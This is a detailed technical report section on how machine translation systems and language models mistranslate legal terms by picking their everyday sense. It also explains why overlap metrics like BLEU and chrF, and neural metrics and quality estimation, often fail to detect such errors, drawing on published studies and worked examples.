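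Neural translation systems, which have been standard since about 2017, do not carry out this calculation. As Killman explains, they convert the source sentence into numbers that represent each word in its context. They then produce the translation one word at a time, calculating the probability of each possible next word from the source sentence and the words already written. A mechanism called attention gives more weight to the source words that matter most at each step. No step lists the senses of "leave" and picks one. *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) reviews research that found that the upper layers of the network that processes the source text can separate a word's senses without explicit help. But the network learns to do this from examples, and if nearly all the examples of "leave" are about holidays, mistakes on the others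 add little to the error that training is meant to reduce. Bayes' rule describes that tendency, but nobody can read the 2% or the 20 to 1 from a real system.

The share of legal text in a real training set can be very small. Haque, Hasanuzzaman and Way (2019), in *Investigating Terminology Translation in Statistical and Neural Machine Translation*, trained English–Hindi systems on 1,243,024 sentence pairs, of which at most 7,374, or 0.6%, came from court judgments. More legal text is available for the European languages, because the EU and the United Nations publish large amounts of it in translation, and developers train on it. That may not help with "leave", because EU employment law includes directives on parental leave. A system trained on EU legislation may have processed many more legal texts about time off than about permission to appeal.

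### What the surrounding words contribute

*Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a way to measure the pull of context. It calls a source word an "attractor" if it appears in the training data near an ambiguous word, and it measures how strongly each attractor goes with each sense. One measure is a plain count of how often they occur together, and the other compares this with what chance would produce. The bias of a whole sentence *S* towards a sense *s* is the average over its words:

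$$DB(S, s) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|} DB(w_i, s)$$

Words with no known link to the sense count as zero. For "spring", words about weather would pull towards the season and words about mattresses towards the coil. A system can mistranslate the word when the sentence contains strong attractors for a sense the writer did not intend.

In "leave to appeal", the word "appeal" is a strong attractor for the legal sense. In "leave granted", the word "granted" probably does little to separate the two senses, because both employers and courts grant leave. The next sentence of the judgment, which often mentions the appeal, could make the meaning clear, and so could the title page. But translation systems have traditionally processed one sentence at a time. A system that receives only "Leave granted." has none of this context, and a human translator given only those two words might hesitate too.

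Some research, such as *Improving Word Sense Disambiguation in Neural Machine Translation with Salient Document Context* (2023), tries to help systems choose the right meaning by giving them context from the document, but evaluations often remove that context. In *MILPaC*, Mahapatra, Datta and colleagues (2023) tested systems on Indian legal texts that they had divided into separate questions, answers and sentences. For a new collection of Indian judgments in Mizo, a language of north-east India, professional translators worked on complete documents so that they could resolve ambiguities, but the machine translation system was trained and tested on individual sentence pairs.

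Even with more context in the sentence, a system can choose the wrong meaning. Killman's Spanish sentence about "abordaje" (a collision between ships) mentions vessels, territorial waters and a convention on collisions, yet Google's neural system translated the word as "boarding" near the end. The company's older system had translated it as "collision" twice and then as "approach". Killman suggests that the two designs fail differently here, since the older kind could use only nearby words, whereas a neural system has the whole sentence but can still give weight to the wrong part of it.

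### Tests of ambiguous words

DiBiMT, a benchmark from 2022, tests how translation systems handle words with several meanings. Each test sentence contains an ambiguous English word and comes with lists of good translations and bad ones, which express the wrong sense. According to *Towards Effective Disambiguation*, the target languages are Spanish, Italian, German, Russian and Chinese, and the original tests covered Google Translate and DeepL as well as open systems. All the systems were biased against rare senses and did worse on words with many senses. This bias may also affect semi-technical legal terms, because their legal sense is usually the rarer one in general text.

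*Code-Switching with Word Senses for Pretraining in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) explains that accuracy is the number of good translations divided by the number of good and bad ones, leaving out any translation on neither the good list nor the bad list. A system with 40 good translations, 20 bad ones and 40 on neither list would score 67%, although only 40 of its 100 answers were known to be right. In the original tests, about half of the discarded translations had problems such as omitted words, words copied from the source or invented content. A legal version of the test would probably discard many translations, because a court term can have more acceptable translations than anyone thinks to list.

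Verbs were especially difficult compared with nouns. In the same 2023 work, a research system with ordinary pretraining scored 15.34% on Italian verbs. Pretraining that used word senses raised the score to 17.65%, which still means more than four bad translations for every good one.

Earlier tests had similar results. *A Survey on Semantic Processing Techniques* (2023) describes one in which neural systems resolved about 70% of ambiguities but had trouble with uncommon senses. It also describes MuCoW, a test set built automatically from translated texts and a multilingual dictionary of word senses. All these tests used general language and systems from 2023 or earlier. They support the explanation above, but their scores can't be converted into error rates for contracts or judgments.

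### From phrase tables to language models

Killman recounts that the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that machines could never reproduce the knowledge of the world that people use to choose between meanings. Translation systems at the time relied on dictionaries and grammar rules. Statistical systems, which learned from millions of translated sentences, replaced them in the 2000s. Google Translate was a statistical system from 2007 until the end of 2016.

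A statistical system divided each sentence into short phrases and looked them up in a table of scored translations. It combined these scores with another for how likely the result was in the target language. It tended to use longer phrases because they contain more context. If the table had a good entry for "leave granted", the system could translate the term correctly without any legal knowledge. Otherwise it would translate "leave" and "granted" separately.

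Even when the right entry existed, the system could reject it. Scores for long phrases are unreliable because the phrases are rare, so developers added a check called lexical weighting. It compared a phrase's translation with the usual translations of its individual words and lowered the score if they did not match. Killman notes that this could eliminate a good but improbable translation. Legal phrases seem particularly prone to this because, for example, "anumati" (permission) is not the usual Hindi translation of "leave".

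Haque and colleagues compared a statistical system with a neural one on court judgments. Two annotators marked 3,064 legal terms in 1,270 test sentences and recorded acceptable variants, such as the two Hindi words for "affidavit". A native Hindi speaker then classified each system's translation of each term.

| | Statistical | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| English to Hindi: all term errors | 303 (9.9%) | 253 (8.3%) |
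| Wrong word chosen | 77 (2.5%) | 44 (1.4%) |
| Term left out | 53 (1.7%) | 56 (1.8%) |
| Hindi to English: all term errors | 396 (12.9%) | 353 (11.5%) |
| Wrong word chosen | 139 (4.5%) | 90 (2.9%) |
| Term left out | 38 (1.2%) | 86 (2.8%) |

The neural system chose fewer wrong words in both directions. But it left out more than twice as many terms when translating from Hindi to English, and a reader without the source can't notice a missing term in a smooth sentence.

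Most everyday-sense errors would fall under "Wrong word chosen", but that category also covers wrong legal terms and words that are simply wrong. A separate category for ambiguity in the translation itself was almost empty. The statistical system translated "victim" as "shikaar", which can be correct, but the word meant "hunt" in the resulting sentence.

These rates are low, perhaps because the test sentences came from the same collection of judgments as the legal part of the training data, so some of the phrases would have been familiar. Killman describes a stronger case of this in TransLI, a statistical system trained on the decisions of Canada's federal courts for use in those courts. It translated "demande" as "application" and "raisons" as "grounds", where a general system might well have written "request" and "reasons". It also scored higher than the Google Translate of its day on automatic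 metrics. In the invented numbers above, training on the right courts moves a system from the 2% column towards the 20% column or beyond.

Specialised training doesn't remove the problem. The European Commission's neural system, eTranslation, draws on the EU's own translations, but Killman reports that studies of its German and Slovene output found errors in terminology and in words with several meanings.

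Large language models learn mostly from ordinary text rather than from paired translations, and users can give them a whole document with an instruction. In *Large Language Models "Ad Referendum"*, Briva-Iglesias, Cavalheiro Camargo and Dogru (2024) compared GPT-4 and an open language model, Vicuna, with Google Translate in 2023, using a 537-word English contract translated into Spanish, Catalan, Turkish and Brazilian Portuguese. One professional translator judged 30 segments in each language, and the same person judged Spanish and Catalan. In Spanish, GPT-4 and Google each kept all the meaning in 25 segments. GPT-4 was slightly ahead in Catalan (22 to 20), and Google was well ahead in Turkish (22 to 16). Vicuna was far behind throughout. With 30 segments and one judge, the Spanish and Catalan results are too close to show whether GPT-4 or Google is better.

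Briva-Iglesias and colleagues saw consistency as GPT-4's main advantage. The contract used "trust loan" four times, and GPT-4 translated it into Turkish as "güven kredisi" each time, while Google used three different terms. Consistency is useful in a contract, but "güven" is the ordinary Turkish word for trust in the sense of confidence, and the contract concerned a legal trust. GPT-4 therefore seems to have made the same everyday-sense error four times. One of Google's terms, "emanet kredi", at least suggests property in someone's keeping, but a consistency check would have favoured GPT-4.

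### What error studies of legal text have found

Killman's earlier study of Spanish Supreme Court summaries comes closest to directly testing difficult legal vocabulary. He collected 621 difficult terms and phrases from a text of more than 12,000 words, ran the text through Google Translate, which was then a statistical system, and judged their English translations. The system translated 400 of them (64%) appropriately.

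The system translated 191 of the 370 context-dependent terms correctly (52%), compared with 209 of the other 251 (83%). This gap is what one would expect if choosing between meanings were the main difficulty, but the 370 terms also include fixed expressions and prepositional phrases that a system could get wrong without using an everyday meaning.

The statistical version of Google Translate could translate one legal term well and the next badly. It translated "responsabilidad" as "liability" and "disposiciones" as "provisions", which are correct but not the most obvious choices. But it translated "supuesto", which means "case" in that passage, as "theory". The later neural version wrote "assumption", the everyday meaning, and DeepL wrote "case". Killman saw no clear improvement in terminology from Google's statistical version to its neural one, at least in this one sentence.

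Some of the most damaging examples come from Arabic family law. The Moroccan family code uses a word that literally means "bed" for the marital relationship that establishes paternity. Google Translate's English version began "The Mattress, with its conditions, is considered a definitive proof of Paternity". That is absurd enough to warn a reader, but its translation of a divorce ruling is worse. The judge had ordered a husband to pay his wife what he owed her, including maintenance and the compensation due to a divorced wife. The Arabic term for this compensation is related to enjoyment. In Google Translate's version, the judge had ruled on the "duties of the wife to the husband of maintenance and pleasure". The system used the everyday sense of the compensation term and also reversed who owed what to whom.

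In a 2023 study, an Arabic speaker checked Google Translate's English versions of 1,015 legal terms from several Arab countries and accepted only about 2%. This low figure probably reflects the choice of terms and a strict standard as much as the software. About 63% of the terms had errors of ambiguity, register or fit with the target legal system, but the results combine these into one total. The share was 65% when the same terms appeared in sentences, so the surrounding words didn't help. No second annotator checked the classification. The study documents very serious everyday-sense errors but doesn't give a usable rate for them.

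Mahapatra and colleagues instead asked how satisfied law students were with machine translations. Their dataset, MILPaC, has 17,853 pairs of texts in English and nine Indian languages, taken from statutes, an intellectual property guide and a government booklet of questions about competition law. The systems they tested included Google, Microsoft, two GPT-3.5 models and several open ones. Google, Microsoft and IndicTrans, an open system for Indian languages, did best overall. Five senior law students first checked the human translations and gave 94% of them 4 or 5 out of 5. Students then rated the output of some of the systems.

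A student's rating is valuable because she knows both the language and some law. But a rating for a whole passage doesn't show how many terms it contains or how many were mistranslated, and a passage with one mistranslated term can still deserve a 4. MILPaC also contains no judgments, so phrases such as "leave granted" would rarely appear.

The most recent count comes from *Towards English–Mizo Legal Machine Translation* (2026). Singh, Boyshana and colleagues collected 13,168 sentence pairs from judgments of the Gauhati High Court and the Supreme Court of India and used them to adapt NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. They then compared the adapted model's output with the human translations on 230 segments containing legal terms.

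| Outcome in the 230 segments | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice as the human translator | 150 | 65.2% |
| English word kept where the translator used Mizo | 50 | 21.7% |
| Mizo word used where the translator kept English | 19 | 8.3% |
| Different but equally good Mizo word | 7 | 3.0% |
| Mizo word that changes the legal meaning | 5 | 2.2% |
| Segment left in English | 4 | 1.7% |

The 21.7% is a disagreement rate, and only some of the disagreements are errors. Mizo has no traditional vocabulary for the common law, and the human translators kept many English words. They kept "court" and "FIR" (the police report that starts a criminal case in India) nearly always, "evidence" about 37% of the time and "accused" under 9% of the time. A system that keeps "evidence" is doing what the translators often did. Keeping the English word may leave readers with no English worse off, but it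 avoids an everyday-sense error. Mizo is therefore a poor guide to Hindi, where a system can nearly always find a native word, whether or not it is the right one.

The 2.2% is closer to the subject of this report, but it is based on only five of 230 segments, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 1% to 5%. In the published example, "accused" is translated as a word that means "troublemaker". That word implies that the defendant has done something wrong, which is a serious mistake in a judgment, but it isn't the everyday meaning of "accused" either. It is therefore unclear how many of the five are everyday-sense errors.

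Singh and colleagues also deliberately selected segments with legal terms. Their 2.2% is a share of segments, whereas Haque and colleagues counted individual terms and Killman counted terms he already knew were hard, so ranking the three systems by these percentages would be a mistake.

None of these studies reports how often a system gave a semi-technical term its everyday meaning when the term was used in its legal sense. Haque and colleagues come nearest, because they counted terms one by one. If a fifth of their 3,064 terms were semi-technical, as in Killman's sample, and all 44 of the neural system's wrong word choices into Hindi fell on those, the rate would be about 7%. Both assumptions are guesses, and the first comes from a sample of difficult Spanish terms. But the calculation shows that the rate for semi-technical terms could be much higher than the overall 1.4%.

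### Other causes, and newer models

Rarity doesn't explain every failure with legal terms. In *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (2026) adapted NLLB-200 to Nheengatu, an Amazonian language with an estimated 6,000 to 10,000 speakers, partly by using a 2023 translation of the Brazilian Constitution. They set aside whole articles for testing. They closely examined 20 segments translated with a smaller and a larger model and counted 90 missed terms. These came from 60 glossary entries, which had appeared a median of ten times in training. Only eight of the 60 had appeared twice or less.

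Carraro and colleagues instead point to inconsistent translations as an important cause. The written sources translated several of the terms in more than one way, so the model learned from conflicting examples. This resembles the invented "consideration" example above, where the legal sense lost because it was split between several translations. Carraro and colleagues don't claim that inconsistency accounts for all the errors. Nheengatu spelling also varies, and their automatic count of correct terms misses some valid forms. The system used more of the expected terms when they were supplied along with the sentence, which suggests that some of what it lacked was knowledge of wording rather than law.

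All of these counts come from systems that are older or much smaller than the strongest models of late 2026. The Spanish and Hindi results date from 2014 and 2019, the legal tests of language models used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the two studies from October 2026 adapted models from a family that Meta released in 2022. Current models were trained on far more legal text and can take in a whole judgment at once, which should weaken two of the causes. Given a complete Supreme Court judgment, a current model is unlikely to translate "leave granted" as a holiday.

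That expectation depends on how people use the model. If software cuts a judgment into sentences and sends them separately, the model can't use the rest of the document as context, however good it is. Models may also keep mistranslating less obvious terms, such as "trust" in the Turkish contract, after they get the famous ones right. And in languages with little translated law, a larger model may not help much. Carraro and colleagues' model with 1.3 billion parameters did better than their 600-million-parameter one when translating into Portuguese, but not when translating unseen articles of the Constitution into Nheengatu.

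## Why do word-overlap scores such as BLEU miss the error?

The error counts so far came from people who checked translations term by term, which takes days. Developers who change a system every day need something faster, and BLEU has been the standard metric for most of the past twenty years. It counts the words and phrases that a machine translation shares with a reference translation, without distinguishing legal terms from other words. Mistranslating "consideration" as "consideración", in the sense of thoughtfulness, therefore lowers the score no more than any other word in the same position that differs from the reference.

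### How BLEU is calculated

*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced the score as an inexpensive substitute for human judges, whose evaluations could take months. Its premise was that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one.

BLEU splits the machine translation into n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words (punctuation marks count as words). For each length from one to four, it calculates the precision, *p*ₙ, which is the share of the machine's n-grams that also appear in the reference. Without a limit on matches, a system that wrote only "the" seven times would have a single-word precision of 7/7 against the reference "The cat is on the mat". BLEU therefore clips the count, so that an n-gram can match only as often as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs there twice, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

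BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, the fourth root of their product, so the score is zero if any one of them is zero. That can easily happen with a single sentence but hardly ever happens with a large test set.

Precision alone would also favour very short output. A system that translated a long sentence as "of the" could have perfect precision. BLEU lowers the score of such output with a brevity penalty, *BP*, which depends on the length of the machine translation (*c*) and of the reference (*r*):

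$$\text{BLEU} = BP \times \sqrt[4]{p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

BLEU's brevity penalty is about 0.78 for a 12-word output with a 15-word reference. Output at least as long as the reference gets no penalty, because extra words already lower the precisions.

The score runs from 0 to 1, though most researchers multiply it by 100. Good translations score far below the maximum. In the IBM tests, a human translator scored 34.7 when each sentence had four references and 25.7 when it had two. IBM designed BLEU for several references, but *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) notes that researchers now normally use one.

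### A wrong term that scores 87

Suppose an English judgment contains the sentence "The court held that the promise was unenforceable because it was made without consideration." The only reference translation, which has 15 tokens counting the full stop, is "El tribunal declaró que la promesa no era exigible porque se hizo sin contraprestación." A careful translator might add a note on the English rule, but the Spanish correctly conveys that nobody gave anything in return for the promise.

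A system that makes the everyday-sense error writes "sin consideración" (thoughtlessly) and leaves everything else the same. Fourteen of the 15 words match the reference. The wrong word appears in two of the 14 two-word sequences, two of the 13 three-word sequences and two of the 12 four-word sequences. The BLEU score is 86.7.

Three correct translations do worse:

| Machine translation | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | BLEU |
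|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "... se hizo sin **consideración** ." (wrong) | 14/15 | 12/14 | 11/13 | 10/12 | 86.7 |
| "... la promesa no **resultaba** exigible ..." | 14/15 | 12/14 | 10/13 | 8/12 | 80.0 |
| "... se hizo sin **nada a cambio** ." | 14/17 | 12/16 | 11/15 | 10/14 | 75.4 |
| "El tribunal **resolvió** que la promesa **carecía de fuerza obligatoria** porque se hizo sin contraprestación ." | 11/16 | 8/15 | 5/14 | 3/13 | 41.7 |

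The second row replaces "era" (was) with "resultaba", which means practically the same here. This harmless change lowers the score more than the legal error does only because "era" is in the middle of the sentence, where a different word breaks more word sequences. The third row describes the concept ("without anything in return") instead of naming it, which is also acceptable. The last row says the court ruled that the promise had no binding force. This is arguably the more exact statement of English law, since a promise without consideration doesn't create a contract at all, yet it scores less than half as much as the wrong translation.

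BLEU also gives the same score to every wrong or missing word in the same place. A translator who kept the English word, "sin consideration", perhaps with a note elsewhere, would score 86.7, and so would a system that wrote "sin paraguas" (without an umbrella).

More references would help with only part of this problem. If the evaluators added the last row as a second reference, that translation would score 100, but "sin consideración" would still score 86.7. The next good paraphrase would also lose points until somebody wrote a reference that resembled it.

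### One wrong word in a judgment

A score of 86.7 is visibly below 100, but in a longer text most of the difference disappears. Suppose a system translates 1,000 words exactly as the reference does, except for a one-word legal term in the middle of a sentence. Because of that error, one single word, two pairs, three triples and four sequences of four no longer match the reference. Ignoring sentence breaks, which hardly change the result, the precisions are 999/1000, 997/999, 995/998 and 993/997, and BLEU is 99.75, a quarter of a point below a perfect score. In a judgment of 5,000 words, the same error would lower the score by a twentieth of a point.

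An error in "Leave granted" would lower the score even less. Counting the full stop as a word, the sentence contains three words, two pairs, one triple and no sequence of four. If the reference is equally short and both words are wrong, the score of an otherwise perfect 5,000-word judgment falls by about 0.025 points.

In practice, no system reproduces a reference exactly. Synonyms and changes in word order lower the score by tens of points, so nobody could notice a quarter-point drop.

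### The case for BLEU, and its critics

Papineni and colleagues wrote that BLEU needs to match human judgment only when averaged over a test corpus, not on each sentence. They gave the example of a system that writes "East Asian economy" where all the references have "economy of East Asia". The system loses points unfairly on that phrase. But all systems are scored in the same way, and the references come from translators with different styles, so the unfairness should cancel out when developers compare systems over many sentences. The first results supported this. BLEU scores for three machine systems and two human translators correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of English speakers, who judged only readability and fluency, and at 0.96 with the ratings of bilingual judges, who could read the Chinese source.

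The defence works for general quality but not for rare, important words. Averaging removes errors that affect all systems alike, but it can't add weight to a word that had almost none. If one system always writes "consideración" and another always writes "nada a cambio", BLEU will score the first higher on every such sentence, and adding more sentences will only make that result more certain.

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn published the best-known early criticism of BLEU, *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, in 2006. They pointed out that BLEU weights all words equally, so leaving out a word that carries the meaning lowers the score no more than leaving out "the". They also showed that BLEU constrains word order very little. For one 18-word machine translation, they counted at least 40,320 ways to reorder its pieces without lowering the score.

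Their examples from real evaluations are stronger evidence. In a 2005 competition organised by the US standards institute NIST, the Arabic–English entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had helped produce this entry by choosing among machine-generated phrases and editing the result, which gave it an advantage. In one sentence, the reference said that Iran's foreign minister "would boycott" a conference. The winning entry said that he "will not attend", which means much the same but shares no words with "would boycott". The system that BLEU ranked second left this out and referred instead to the minister's "statements to the conference". It matched 27 single words, while the winner matched 24. Two judges gave it 3 and 2 out of 5 for meaning, and gave the winner 5 and 4.

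Callison-Burch and colleagues still thought BLEU suitable for tracking broad changes to one system or comparing systems of similar design. But they listed "monitoring improvements that occur infrequently within a test corpus" among its inappropriate uses, and a fix for a particular legal term is usually that kind of improvement. They also suggested re-examining earlier research on choosing between word senses, which had seemed to fail because BLEU didn't rise. Some of that work may have corrected the kind of errors discussed here without anyone noticing.

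In a later, more systematic review, *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) examined 284 correlations from 34 papers. He concluded that the evidence supports BLEU for diagnostic evaluation of translation systems, its original purpose, but not for evaluating individual texts. The evidence therefore doesn't support using BLEU to decide whether a court can safely publish a particular translated judgment.

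Mathur and colleagues found that even the correlations for whole systems can make BLEU look more reliable than it is. A few very bad systems in a comparison raise the correlation, because any metric will score them low. In data from a 2019 competition, BLEU correlated at 0.97 with human ratings of 22 English–German systems, but at only 0.81 once two outliers were removed. For English–Kazakh, removing outliers lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.58. They also compared pairs of systems and found that when BLEU rose by one or two points, the gain most papers reported, human judges saw a real improvement only about half the time. They recommended replacing BLEU with other metrics, including chrF.

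### Ranking systems for Indian courts

Which legal translation systems look best still depends on overlap scores. *Findings of the JUST-NLP 2025 Shared Task* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes an English-to-Hindi translation competition meant to help Hindi speakers use a legal system that works largely in English. Teams trained their systems on 50,000 sentence pairs from judgments, petitions, bail applications and other legal documents. The organisers scored seven entries on 5,000 test sentences.

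They ranked the entries by "AutoRank", the plain average of six metrics. Four measure overlap with the reference: BLEU, METEOR (which can also match word stems and synonyms), TER (the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference) and chrF++ (a variant of chrF that also counts words). The other two, BERTScore and COMET, use neural networks.

| | BLEU | METEOR | TER (lower is better) | chrF++ | BERTScore | COMET | AutoRank |
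|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-SVNIT (1st) | 51.61 | 75.80 | 37.09 | 73.29 | 92.61 | 76.36 | 72.10 |
| FourCorners (2nd) | 50.19 | 69.54 | 42.32 | 73.67 | 92.70 | 75.74 | 69.92 |
| Tokenizers (7th) | 34.08 | 61.78 | 55.25 | 56.75 | 87.39 | 65.20 | 58.32 |

Four of the six metrics are overlap scores, but their influence on the ranking is even greater than that share suggests, because the metrics that vary most have the most effect on the order in a plain average. BLEU ranges over more than 17 points, while BERTScore ranges over about five. METEOR and TER account for nearly nine tenths of the winner's lead over the runner-up.

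The organisers cite the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation for AutoRank, but the conference's version is very different. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) combine language-model judges with metrics trained on human ratings. They leave out BLEU and use chrF++ only for Bhojpuri and Maasai, where they don't know whether the newer metrics are reliable. They warn that chrF++, like BLEU, has repeatedly correlated poorly with human judgments. For systems the conference selects for human evaluation, that evaluation replaces the automatic ranking. Two of the Indian teams had people rate their translations, but the competition had no common human evaluation and no count of legal terms.

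Such terms could affect the ranking only slightly. The Hindi side of the test set has 133,471 words. If a system matched the reference exactly except for 100 wrong legal terms, its BLEU score would be about 99.8, or 0.2 points below a perfect score. The top two teams were 1.4 points apart.

A system was also unlikely to learn to translate "leave granted" from the competition's data. The organisers removed every training and validation sentence with fewer than five words because they judged that models learn little from very short sentences. This would have excluded the phrase wherever it stood alone as a sentence.

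Singh, Kumar and colleagues conclude that systems "optimized with BLEU and chrF++" were the most reliable. This is close to circular, since they measure reliability by averaging metrics that include BLEU and chrF++. The clearest case is FourCorners. Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot (2025) explain in *Cold Starts and Hard Cases* that the team first trained its model on the easier sentences, then used reinforcement learning on the hard ones. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Here the scores were BLEU, chrF++ and ROUGE-L, another overlap metric. The team had the highest chrF++ in the competition, but Kocmi and colleagues warn that training a system on the metric used to evaluate it can inflate its scores. The FourCorners system may well have translated better, but these scores can't show by how much. Nor do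 they support the organisers' further conclusion that today's systems can produce translations "suitable for real-world legal applications".

### Does chrF capture legal terminology?

The best argument for overlap scores in law is that legal wording should be exact, so a translation should closely match the official one. An, Jungo and colleagues (July 2026) use this argument to justify chrF in *Reasoning Before Translation*, writing that it is effective at capturing "lexical and terminological accuracy", which matters especially in law.

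ChrF compares sequences of characters instead of words, usually one to six characters long. It averages precision over these lengths, does the same for recall (the share of the reference's sequences that appear in the output), and combines the two averages into one score, normally with more weight on recall. This helps with languages that have many word endings, because a word with the wrong ending still gets most of the credit.

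An and colleagues used chrF to select training data and, in a separate experiment, as a reward in reinforcement learning. To create the training data, they had DeepSeek-R1 translate 40,000 sentences of Swiss legislation and write out its reasoning. They kept the translations that scored above the median chrF of 64.19 and trained smaller models on the reasoning behind them, together with the official translations. In the reinforcement learning experiment, the model produced four translations of each sentence, and the reward for each was its chrF score plus a fixed amount for following the required format.

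The argument is stronger in Switzerland than in most places because all the language versions of a Swiss statute state the same law. The reference translation is therefore much closer to being the only correct one than it would be for an English judgment translated for a Spanish lawyer.

Even so, chrF has no way to tell a term from any other string of letters. These are its scores for the translations above, with the usual settings:

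| Machine translation | Correct? | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| "resultaba" for "era" | yes | 80.0 | 92.5 |
| "sin consideración" | no | 86.7 | 86.9 |
| "sin consideration" (English word kept) | yes, with an explanation | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| "sin nada a cambio" | yes | 75.4 | 79.1 |
| "resolvió ... carecía de fuerza obligatoria" | yes | 41.7 | 68.8 |

ChrF does better than BLEU in one respect, since it now penalizes the harmless change of verb less than the legal error. But the error still scores higher than the other three correct translations. It also scores higher than the English word, which BLEU scored the same, because "consideración" and "contraprestación" both begin with "con" and end with "ación". Everyday-sense errors may often have this advantage in related languages, where the misleading word looks like the source word and may share a Latin prefix or ending with the right term.

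All five translations would pass the Swiss filter's cut-off of 64.19, so DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in favour of the wrong word would have stayed in the training data, next to an official translation with the right one. The reward could do more damage. If the model's four attempts were the last four rows of the table, "sin consideración" would get the highest reward, and training would make it more likely. An attempt that matched the official wording would score 100 and beat it. Training with ChrF as the reward therefore teaches the right term if the model already produces it sometimes, in a sentence that otherwise resembles the reference.

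The training did improve the models by other measures. With reinforcement learning, the chrF score of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, rose from 56.73 to 57.32. Its score on COMET, which wasn't part of the reward, rose from 82.49 to 83.08. The gains were larger for two smaller models. So the models learned more than how to raise their chrF scores, though a better average doesn't show whether a particular term is translated correctly.

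An and colleagues also compared their metrics with the judgment of a legal expert, who rated 240 translations from 1 to 10 for accuracy, fluency and preservation of legal meaning. The correlation between these ratings and chrF was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The published p-values fit a sample of about 150 better than one of 240, but the 95% interval is roughly −0.1 to 0.2 at either size. The expert gave each translation a single overall rating, so the result doesn't measure terminology separately. A metric that captured terminology well should still have correlated more strongly with the ratings, unless terms hardly affected them. COMET's correlation was higher but still weak, at 0.24.

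## Do neural metrics and language-model judges catch the error?

Unlike BLEU and chrF, neural metrics compare meanings, at least approximately, so they could in principle give "permission" and "time off" different scores. Large language models can also judge translations and explain what is wrong with them. On legal text, the best of these methods match lawyers' judgments of overall quality moderately well, but that doesn't show whether they detect a single wrong term.

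### How a neural metric arrives at a score

A neural metric uses a language model to convert each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. Words with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. BERTScore, one of the six metrics in the Indian competition, pairs each word of the machine translation with the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities. It then does the same for each word of the reference and combines the two averages.

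The Spanish sentence in which a promise was made "sin consideración" (thoughtlessly) instead of "sin contraprestación" (without anything in return) shares 14 of its 15 words with the reference. If we assume, for illustration, that the remaining pair has a similarity of 0.6, BERTScore is (14 + 0.6)/15, or 0.97. The correct paraphrase "sin nada a cambio" replaces one word with three. If each of the three has a similarity of 0.5 to its closest match, that translation scores about 0.94. This calculation is simplified, because BERTScore splits some words into pieces and changing a word slightly alters its neighbours' vectors, but the wrong translation can still score higher.

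COMET learns from human ratings instead of applying a fixed formula. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding et al., 2024) describes how a language model turns the source, the machine translation and the reference into one vector each, and a small network computes a score from these vectors and some combinations of them. Training minimizes the average squared difference between the network's scores and human ones. The human scores come from the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) and include both general quality ratings and MQM annotations.

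xCOMET, a later version, also predicts which words are wrong and how serious each error is. Google's MetricX likewise learns from human ratings, but it predicts a penalty, so lower is better. According to Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, the newest version builds on Google's open language model Gemma 3, and a companion model, GemSpanEval, marks errors with a severity and a category.

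Quality estimation scores a translation against the source text alone, without a human reference translation. It is the only kind of metric a court could use on a new judgment, since a court that already had a human translation wouldn't need a machine one.

Metrics are usually less accurate without a reference translation. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna et al., 2026), a Meta project on translation for 1,600 languages, compared metrics with human ratings in 144 translation directions. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the metric and the raters put the translations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. xCOMET's correlation was 0.47 with only the reference and 0.32 with only the source, and MetricX's fell from 0.45 to 0.37. Meta's own new metric, BLASER 3, reached 0.47 with only the source, so some of the loss is avoidable.

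### Why the everyday meaning can score well

Out of context, "chutti swikriti" is a good translation of "leave granted", and a personnel department could use it. A quality-estimation metric that receives only these two phrases has no more evidence about the intended sense than the translation system had, and both were trained mostly on general text. The metric can therefore repeat the system's mistake and give the translation a high score. A reference containing "anumati" (permission) would supply the missing information, so the reference matters more for this error than for most others.

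A metric may also learn to accept the error from the human ratings it is trained on. The 2022 WMT data covers news, e-commerce, social media and conversation, according to Zouhar and colleagues, and only 6% of the errors that annotators marked in it were terminology errors. If annotators don't notice that a legal term was translated in its everyday sense, the metric is trained on a rating that counts the sentence as correct.

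Metrics can also give too little weight to a single wrong word. Alastruey and colleagues checked by hand where metrics and human raters disagreed. When only the key word was wrong, the metrics often scored the sentence much higher than the raters did. In one example, a Swedish sentence says that one of the cucumbers grew bigger, but the English translation says a tomato did. The rating guidelines give this a 2 because crucial information is wrong, but the metrics scored it higher. The metrics also tended to favour literal translations. The check covered Swedish–English and Italian–Romanian in both directions, but it produced examples without counts, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

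An everyday-sense error should be harder to detect than the tomato error. Any bilingual dictionary shows that the Swedish word for cucumber doesn't mean tomato, so a metric can detect the conflict from the source alone. But the dictionary lists time off as a meaning of "leave", so to detect this error the metric has to identify which sense the source uses.

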